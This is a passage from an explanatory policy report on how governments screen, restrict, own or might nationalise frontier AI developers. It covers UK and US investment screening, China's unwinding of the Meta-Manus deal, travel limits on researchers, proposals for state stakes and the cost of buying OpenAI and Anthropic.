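5. A minister clears the deal or makes a final order. As UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains, an order can impose conditions, prohibit the purchase or unwind it. A condition might keep the fund's directors away from source code.
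6. The fund can ask the High Court to review the order, normally within 28 days. Judges examine whether the minister acted lawfully and fairly, and leave the security judgement mostly to him. In 2024 the court rejected the first challenge of this kind, from the investment group LetterOne, which had to sell a British broadband company because of its Russian shareholders.

Buyers have less scope to challenge decisions in court in the United States. Courts cannot review the president's decision to block a deal, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it.

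If the fund bought only 20%, it would not have to notify the government, which could still call in the deal if the shares gave the fund material influence over the company. Officials can also call in purchases of assets, including licences to use a technology. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensor technology to a company in Beijing, the first deal blocked under the Act.

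The UK government rarely blocks deals under the National Security and Investment Act. In the year to March 2026, it received 1,324 notifications, 1,135 of them mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). It reviewed 1,220 deals and called in 54 of them, plus six that nobody had notified (Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*). Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) counts nine final orders, down from 17 the year before, and only one outright prohibition. Dechert thinks the government may be becoming more selective. These figures don't include buyers who never made an offer because they expected a refusal.

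The AI category has also caught too many harmless deals because it could include companies that merely used AI tools. In March 2026, the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) promised new rules covering only companies that create or modify AI systems. Some respondents to the consultation had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of planned changes does not include one. Such a threshold would be easier for lawyers to apply, but it could miss a small company with an unusual military application.

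### American limits on investment in Chinese AI

The United States also restricts outbound investment. China has plenty of its own money, so the main concern is that American venture capital brings benefits such as management advice, contacts and help with recruitment.

President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, in Executive Order 14105, using his emergency economic powers. The Treasury's detailed rules took effect on 2 January 2025, as Pillsbury's *Taking a Closer Look at the COINS Act* recounts. For AI, they depend on the purpose of the Chinese company's system and on the computing power used to train it:

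| AI system | Rule for an American investor |
|---|---|
| Designed only for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Investment prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Investment prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Investment prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, and not in a category above | Investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days after the deal |

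Systems with certain sensitive purposes, such as cyber security or the control of robots, also require notification, no matter how little computing power went into them. Some investments are exempt, notably shares traded on a stock exchange, so an American pension fund can own shares in Alibaba, but a venture firm cannot fund a new Chinese frontier laboratory. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) adds that Americans may not knowingly direct a foreign company to make a prohibited investment.

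Congress wrote the programme into law in the COINS Act, part of the defence act of 18 December 2025. A president could have revoked Biden's order without Congress, but changing the statute requires new legislation. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro's government to the countries covered, and extends the programme to more technologies. The 2025 rules stay in force until the Treasury issues new ones, which it must do by 13 March 2027, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*.

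Enforcement may be modest. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff (Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026)). With so few officials, the government relies mainly on investors' own lawyers to identify prohibited deals. The president can also exempt an investment he considers in the national interest.

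### China's order to unwind the Manus deal

In April 2026, China used investment screening to stop the American company Meta from buying the AI business Manus, which had already left the country. Manus makes an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks for its users. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China. In spring 2025 Butterfly Effect raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, and by the middle of that year it had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. On 29 December, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the owner of Facebook.

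Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, separates official acts from press reports. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) relays further claims from the Financial Times. Together they give this picture:

| Point | Officials or the companies | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Decision of 27 April 2026 | Foreign acquisition prohibited, parties ordered to withdraw | |
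| Legal basis | Security review of foreign investment | Investigators might also look at tax and currency transfers |
| Reasons | None given | An unnamed source said Beijing wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit with Trump |
| Founders | Not mentioned in the decision | Two co-founders barred from leaving China in March |
| Price | Never disclosed | $2 billion to $2.5 billion |

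An office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus in a one-line decision. The decision did not name Meta, as the Associated Press noted in OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks it was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign AI takeover under China's 2021 screening rules.

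On paper, an American company, Meta, was buying a Singaporean one, Manus. But China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly", and the screening rules apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in a sensitive field such as key technologies. As Chambers reconstructs the argument, Meta was indirectly investing in a Chinese project because Manus's research began in China and roughly the same team carried the same product to Singapore. The decision's wording supports this reading, because it prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" and did not mention shares in any company. The law firm O'Melveny also thinks officials chose that word to look past the corporate structure.

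This approach makes it hard for founders to escape review by registering elsewhere, but Beijing has published no reasons that would help them judge how much connection to China is too much. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, denies that the decision stops AI companies from going abroad. The order did leave Manus free to operate from Singapore, but founders who hope to sell to an American buyer now have reason to worry about a Chinese veto.

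The companies could not appeal, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final and rules out both administrative reconsideration and lawsuits. Parties can try to influence the decision by consulting officials before filing, changing the deal during the review or accepting conditions. Chambers infers that talks with Meta or Manus probably took place and failed, but no public record confirms this.

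Unwinding the deal was slow because it had already closed and Meta had put some of the technology into its own products. In August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would delete part of the data created since the takeover. Users would have to back up and restore anything they wanted to keep. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal rare. China got the company out of American ownership, but Meta's engineers kept whatever they had learned from its staff.

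### The technology catalogue and special state shares

When China's Commerce Ministry began examining the Manus deal in January, it listed technology exports among the matters it would assess. China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added algorithms that recommend content to individual users to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

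The catalogue does not generally ban exports of advanced AI. Item 96 restricts speech recognition, speech synthesis and interfaces for interacting with AI, but Chambers points out that it applies only to technology designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities. Public information does not show whether item 96 covers Manus's software, and officials never announced that it did. Chinese developers also publish the weights of powerful models, which is consistent with the catalogue's limited scope. The government could add an entry to restrict advanced AI more broadly.

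Special state shares, often called golden shares, give officials influence inside a company. A state-backed investor typically buys about 1% of an important subsidiary and gets far more rights than an ordinary 1% shareholder. In 2021, an entity partly owned by a fund of China's internet regulator bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The subsidiary holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese apps. In January 2023, the Financial Times reported a similar purchase of shares in an Alibaba subsidiary.

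A director can hear about a planned sale or relocation long before a screening office does. But the best-known stakes were in subsidiaries that handled news, video and other content for a Chinese audience, so these stakes are better evidence of control over what people read and watch than over frontier models.

### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

China has two kinds of travel limit that apply to AI researchers, and the evidence for them differs.

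The first is a published regulation, State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. It allows the authorities to stop citizens who have broken export control or technology transfer rules from leaving China if the violation may endanger national, industrial or technological security. According to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, the regulation does not specify how long a ban lasts. The Associated Press reports in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials need not tell a person about a ban if doing so could harm national security or a criminal investigation. The person might learn of it only at the airport.

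The second limit is known only from anonymous sources. In May, Bloomberg reported that important AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). The industry ministry did not respond to either report. If they are accurate, this system is much stricter than the published regulation, because it restricts people who have broken no rule.

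China's internet regulator says the September regulation targets illegal cross-border activity and that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. This statement does not address the reports about approval for AI staff. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, worries that a broad idea of national security could expose people to bans without even the regulation's limited protections.

Travel limits can also drive away the people they are meant to keep. A young engineer who expects to need permission to travel later has a reason to leave China before becoming important enough to be restricted. Chinese companies may find it harder to recruit from abroad, and researchers who cannot attend foreign conferences lose some of the contacts that help them keep up with their field.

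### Foreign staff in American laboratories

No general US law requires private AI laboratories to obtain government clearance for their researchers. Staff who handle classified work need a security clearance, and the deemed-export rule restricts what a company can share with some foreign employees. Otherwise, vetting is largely up to the employer. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that companies including Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and applicants. Companies cannot simply reject foreigners, because federal law generally forbids discrimination by national origin and often by citizenship, with exceptions for government security requirements.

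An arrest in October 2026 increased the pressure for stricter rules. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the thumb-sized device on 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the Justice Department (reported in The Straits Times, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*). The FBI's complaint alleges that he was near the room almost a dozen times in September without authority to use it, and that a camera installed after the discovery recorded him checking behind the television (reported in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026).

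These allegations have not been proven in court. Alfozan is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case an attempt to steal sensitive communications, but the complaint does not explain what Alfozan wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

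Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that foreign nationals at AI companies could threaten national security. As Mint relays her argument, a spy doesn't need to steal a model, because knowing what a company is working on and who its partners are is valuable enough. Her argument is sound about what a listening device could reveal, but it does not show that a rule based on nationality would have prevented this case. Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the deemed-export rule would have treated him like an American. OpenAI says it identified him with its own AI models, and its cameras recorded his movements. These methods depend on what a person does and would also work against a disloyal American.

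A nationality rule would exclude many researchers, because so much of the research workforce comes from abroad. MacroPolo, the former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China, 37% in the United States and the rest elsewhere. The share of foreign nationals at frontier laboratories could be quite different, because the sample includes universities and many of these people have since become permanent residents or citizens.

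If AI researchers were removed from their jobs because of their origins, some would work for China. The United States made a similar mistake with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. Officials kept him from leaving for five years, after which he went to China and led the development of its ballistic missiles. Removing a suspected spy may be worth the loss of one expert, but removing thousands of people because of their origins would give a rival many of the skills the policy was supposed to deny it. Laboratories can limit the damage any employee could do by giving sensitive access only to those who need it, checking those people more thoroughly and monitoring everyone, including citizens, for unusual behaviour.

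## Public ownership and state-run development

Screening lets a government block the purchase of an AI developer. A government can also buy or seize a developer itself, or build frontier models in its own laboratory. By December 2026 the United States had done none of these three things, but it owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and its officials had discussed taking shares in OpenAI.

### From minority stakes to a state laboratory

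Nationalisation usually means that a state takes ownership of a company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies", because owning shares in a company does not always bring control, and a government can direct much of what a company does without owning any. Soft nationalisation is extensive state control over AI companies through contracts, security rules and oversight, without a transfer of ownership. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute instead uses the phrase for equity stakes and profit-sharing.

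| Arrangement | Training | Use | Release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholding | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides, unless the state's shares carry a veto | Private investors, plus the state for its own shares |
| Soft nationalisation | Company decides, under state security rules | State sets the terms for its own agencies | State can delay or stop it | Mostly the company, partly the state through contracts |
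| Joint public-private project | A board of officials and companies decides | By agreement | By agreement | Both |
| Seizure of a company | State decides, usually through the existing managers | State decides | State decides | Taxpayers, who compensate the owners and cover later losses |
| State laboratory | State decides | State decides | State decides | Taxpayers |

Options lower in the table generally give the state more control, but they do not always cost more. Soft nationalisation can cost the state less than a shareholding, and a new laboratory can cost less than buying an existing developer.

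### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the fullest American precedent for state control of a technology. The government had paid for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and already owned most of the plants and material. The act transferred both from the army to a new Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission could make bombs only with the president's consent.

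The Act gave the commission ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Anyone else who held any had to hand it over for compensation. Private companies could not own the plants that produced it, except for small research facilities. The Act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone created it.

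Even under this monopoly, the government relied on contractors' expertise. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford.

Congress began to loosen the system in 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors under licence and gave them access to some of the secret data. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel as well. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because the commission was both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

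Some of this could work for AI. A civilian commission could employ experts and keep control away from the armed forces. The licences of 1954 are a closer model than the monopoly of 1946, because they let private companies run dangerous equipment under state supervision. A government could even own the most advanced chips and lease them to approved data centres, as it once leased fuel. It would have to start with new chips, because companies already own millions of older ones.

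The state monopoly over the atomic bomb would be much harder to copy for AI, because private investors own the frontier developers, whose models, unlike the bomb, have customers. A state that took over a frontier developer would have to either cut off the developer's customers or run a commercial software service for them.

Secrecy from creation would come too late for methods that thousands of people already know. Even nuclear secrets were hard to keep. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after the Act, with help from spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Complete state ownership and secrecy kept the United States the only nuclear power for just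 a few years, even though the bomb needed rare material and huge factories, so a similar law could hardly protect software for longer.

### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He thought no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies, manage its military consequences, or be trusted with so much power. He imagined that the leading laboratories would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not necessarily seize anything. He compared the likely relationship between the government and the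 laboratories to the Pentagon's dealings with its large contractors, so his forecast is closest to the joint project in the table.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke responded to such forecasts in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), calling the comparison with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive" because the industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding, which is hard to move to a secret site. They expect the government to add controls gradually as its security concerns grow, until the boundary between regulation and nationalisation is unclear. They think total nationalisation would be a last resort, because the government could meet its needs by combining milder measures. They present this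 as a prediction and do not endorse it.

Events up to the end of 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's view better than Aschenbrenner's. Officials reviewed models before release, cut off foreign users, and excluded a supplier from Pentagon contracts, all without owning any part of a developer. But Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed, and a sudden advance in automated AI research could lead the government to reconsider. His argument about theft has held up, because the leading developers still admit that they cannot protect their weights from the most capable states.

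It is less obvious what ownership would add to these levers. A government interested mainly in cyber defence, weapons and denying technology to China does not need to run a chatbot business. Ownership would help most if the state wanted to decide what a company trains next, because neither a contract nor a power to block releases reliably gives it that control.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether Western governments should centralise development. The arguments run in both directions:

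- A single project would end the race among Western developers, who would no longer have to release a model early to keep up with each other. It might intensify the race with China, which would see an openly strategic programme.
- Pooling chips and researchers could increase the Western lead, while the loss of competition could reduce it.
- Guards and spies would have one target instead of several. The government would probably protect it better, but a successful thief would get everything.
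- Whoever ran the project would have no domestic rival with a comparable model.

Forethought finds the overall balance very unclear, but guesses that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. It therefore recommends work that would improve the outcome whether or not development is centralised over work that makes a single project more likely.

The project's effect on power depends on how much it controls. A government could centralise only the first and most expensive stage of training and forbid the project to do anything else. Several private companies would then adapt the basic model and compete to sell it. The project could not charge monopoly prices to the public or use its profits for lobbying, and no company would gain by rushing its own larger training run. But the people running the project would still have the strongest model before anyone else, and the limits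 on them would be hard to enforce.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a national race to build superintelligence, whether one project runs it or several. They argue that a government has reason to race if it believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both beliefs are true, a rival facing permanent defeat has a strong reason to attack first. They also argue that a hurried project is more likely to lose control of its system, and that a government that succeeds will have more power than a liberal democracy can safely contain.

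They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is easiest to see with made-up payoffs for one state, where higher is better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so holding back is better if p is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma the 4 and the 3 change places, which makes holding back worth 3p and racing worth 3p + 1. Racing is then better however much the state trusts its rival. Inspections and other ways of verifying restraint raise p, so they can change what a rational government does in a trust dilemma.

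The argument depends on whether winning the race alone is worse than mutual restraint. Leaders who are confident that they can control a superintelligence, and that their rival cannot strike in time, will rate winning alone a 5 rather than a 3. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would be dangerous even before anyone wins, because it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

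Several countries could also share a project. Rose Hadshar of Forethought considers a governance model based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. It would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, and a US-led coalition would have to agree on membership and votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, which it presents as work in progress. Smaller members would gain some say over training and release. In return, the United States would give up control over its own developers, and no government has proposed to do this.

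### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which US officials compare to the Manhattan Project, is much more modest. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to run experiments. The order required the department to list at least 20 important scientific problems and to demonstrate progress on one of them within 270 days. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

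The mission is a joint scientific research project. The government decides what its own platform works on and who may use it, but the companies keep their models and decide what to train and release. The project could still give the state experience useful for a laboratory of its own, and staff who can judge developers' claims.

Some advocates want the state to own AI infrastructure permanently. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* compares AI with the dam and factories that the government built at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, starting in the First World War. Henry Ford tried to buy the factories and lease the dam in 1921, but Congress rejected his offer and later created a public power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority. A similar body for AI could own computing centres and power plants, and build models for defence or codebreaking. It would give the government its own AI capability, but no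 power over private AI capabilities.

### The government as a shareholder

The Trump administration has bought stakes in private companies on a scale unprecedented in peacetime. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses the Cato Institute's count, while Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*, counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion. Most of the deals are in chips, minerals and quantum computing. Earlier administrations bought shares mainly during wars or crises and with approval from Congress, which this one did not seek.

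Intel is the largest case. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion of this came from grants already promised to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. Intel therefore gave up shares partly for money it had expected to receive as grants. Some reports give the total as $11.1 billion because they include $2.2 billion in grants Intel had already received.

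The government got no seat on Intel's board. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, it can buy another 5% of the company if Intel gives up majority control of its factories, a condition meant to keep chip production in the country. Otherwise the stake is a volatile financial investment. Its value reached $61 billion before a fall in the share price cut it to about $41 billion.

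The U.S. Steel deal shows that a state can get more control for less money. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, the U.S. government obtained a golden share, which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures. A golden share in an AI developer could require the government's consent before the company moved its weights abroad, sold itself or published a model. That would give the state a permanent say in a few decisions without making it responsible for the company's other decisions.

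When asked in November 2026 about a stake in Nvidia, Trump said, "I would have loved it, but I don't want to get sued," and added that it was probably not too late. Semafor then reported that he was considering one. Export controls restrict Nvidia's sales, so the government would be regulating its own investment. A 10% stake would be worth about $360 billion at the $3.6 trillion valuation given in Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a new ban on sales to China cut the share price by a tenth, the Treasury would lose $36 billion on paper. Officials might still impose the ban, but they would have a new reason to hesitate. The conflict resembles the one that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission.

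Criticism came from both parties. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the libertarian Republican Rand Paul agreed with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

In June 2026, reports emerged that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government taking shares in them. According to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026), Sam Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, and Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks. Soon afterwards, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing a gift of 5% of its shares, which would have been worth nearly $43 billion at the time.

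Altman wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to contribute 5% stakes too. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Creating the fund would probably take an act of Congress. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* points out that the offer followed the administration's request to delay GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had good reason to want the government's goodwill. CBS News' account of federal holdings, published after the midterm elections, mentions no stake in a frontier developer.

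A fund with a 5% stake would distribute money but give the state almost no control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a fund that provides both money and control. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in their own stock. The tax would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a seven-member commission that would vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI business.

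Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that the public should own part of AI because it was built from the writing and knowledge of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He also wants the public to have voting shares and an equal number of seats on each board so that it can block harmful decisions. With half the votes, the commission could stop a release but not order one. Its control would therefore be closer to Amodei's power to block than to Thompson's demand that companies obey.

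Sanders expects a dividend of 5% a year to pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. But fast-growing technology companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares every year or make the companies pay out money they now spend on chips. His office says the companies would bear any losses. If there were losses, the public would lose no money it had paid in, but the payments would shrink.

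Noah Smith compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and asked only that companies submit to the state. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes the same comparison but goes further, arguing that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of such a weapon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake but preferred what he called "pre-distribution" to cash payments.

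Thierer rejects all these plans, including those from AI companies, because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He would use broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation instead. This is a strong reply to the shared-wealth argument for public ownership, because a tax on profits can pay for a dividend without putting officials on company boards. Anthropic has also suggested payments to Americans funded by taxes on AI companies. A tax would not meet the demand for control, but a licensing law could meet much of it. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, notes that sovereign wealth funds normally invest a state's surplus revenue, whereas the proposed fund would start with half of one industry and depend on that industry's success.

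In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author agree with Sanders that the concentration of power among technology oligarchs is the most urgent risk from AI, but they reject his proposed fund. One difficulty is that a fund worth trillions would give the government an interest in the continued dominance of the companies whose power Sanders wants to reduce.

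### Legal barriers to a seizure

A US president cannot simply order officials to take over an AI company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened American steel production, and President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Steel Seizure case. The court held that the president could act only on authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that he had neither.

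Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, which put Truman in the weakest position. A president who seized OpenAI would have a similar problem, because Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953.

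The government had formal control of the mills for most of the eight weeks before the ruling, and then returned them in working order. An unlawful seizure of an AI developer would be harder to reverse, because officials could copy the model weights on the first day, and a judge who later ordered them to delete every copy would have trouble checking that they had.

If Congress authorised a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", normally the market value of what the government took. The requirement probably applies to weights as well as shares, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. Sanders avoids compensation by calling his transfer a tax. Opponents could argue that it is a taking in disguise, or a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the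 states by population.

Soft nationalisation faces a lower legal barrier. When a rule reduces the value of property without taking it, courts usually apply the test from the 1978 *Penn Central* case, weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A developer that could still sell most of its services would probably lose a claim for compensation.

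### What the leading developers would cost

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, including stock options and similar rights. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in early November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The two valuations total about $3 trillion.

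| Purchase | Calculation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of both companies | 0.05 × $3.0 trillion | $150 billion |
| Half of both | 0.5 × $3.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| All of both, at market value | $1.75 trillion + $1.25 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| All of both, with a takeover premium of 30% | 1.3 × $3.0 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| All of both and SpaceX, at market value | $3.0 trillion + $1.95 trillion | $4.95 trillion |

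SpaceX is included because it has merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, but most buyers of an AI developer would not want its rocket business. The table leaves out Google and Meta because their AI divisions have no separate price. Sanders's figure of $7 trillion for half of the industry implies a total of about $14 trillion, so his bill must reach well beyond these companies.

The valuations could also be very inaccurate. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values Anthropic at $1.1 trillion at the offer price, excluding options and restricted stock, or about $1.3 trillion at the first day's closing price. A small group of private investors set OpenAI's valuation. News of a seizure would change both valuations, though courts generally disregard changes in value that the taking itself causes.

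The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so buying both companies at market value would cost more than 40% of a year's budget. If it borrowed the money at 4%, interest would be $120 billion a year. The government would also take over the companies' obligations. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay more than $450 billion for computing power by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045. Anthropic's sales, which were running at $81 billion a year in October, would cover part of this, but many foreign customers might leave a company owned by the US government.

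A new state laboratory would avoid the purchase price, but matching Anthropic's computing power alone would cost more than $70 billion in the first year, based on what the company has committed to pay over the next 12 months. The whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money. The laboratory would also need chips that other buyers have already ordered, and researchers willing to work for a government salary. Seizing Anthropic would not solve the staffing problem either. Each of its seven founders held shares worth more than $18 billion after the offering, and compensation would turn those shares into cash and leave the founders free to go.

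## Countries that depend on foreign models

The United States can debate buying a stake in Anthropic, and can order the company to withdraw a model, because Anthropic is on American territory. Most governments have no frontier developer to buy or command. They can regulate the models sold in their markets, and the European Commission can request a recall under the AI Act. But these powers only let a government refuse a model, not decide whether the capability exists, who else has it, or whether its own hospitals and banks will keep access to it.

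In its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission warned that without its own computing power, models and data infrastructure, Europe would remain a "vulnerable user" of AI systems that "others can suddenly switch off" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

### The June shutdown seen from abroad

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had shown four weeks earlier how suddenly that could happen. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) collected politicians' statements the next day. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be switched off overnight. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, said that British researchers, companies and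 hospitals had been studying or trying out the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that the cut-off was not a misunderstanding and that he thought it inevitable with technologies that shape war.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The Commission began assessing the effects on European users but had no power to restore their access.

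The immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so Carns's hospitals can't have done much with it, and older Claude models kept working. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) doubted that any European company had yet built its business on the new models. A similar order a year after a model's release could do much more harm.

At first Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. That gave the US government a strong reason to end the shutdown. If developers start checking identities, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have much less reason to complain.

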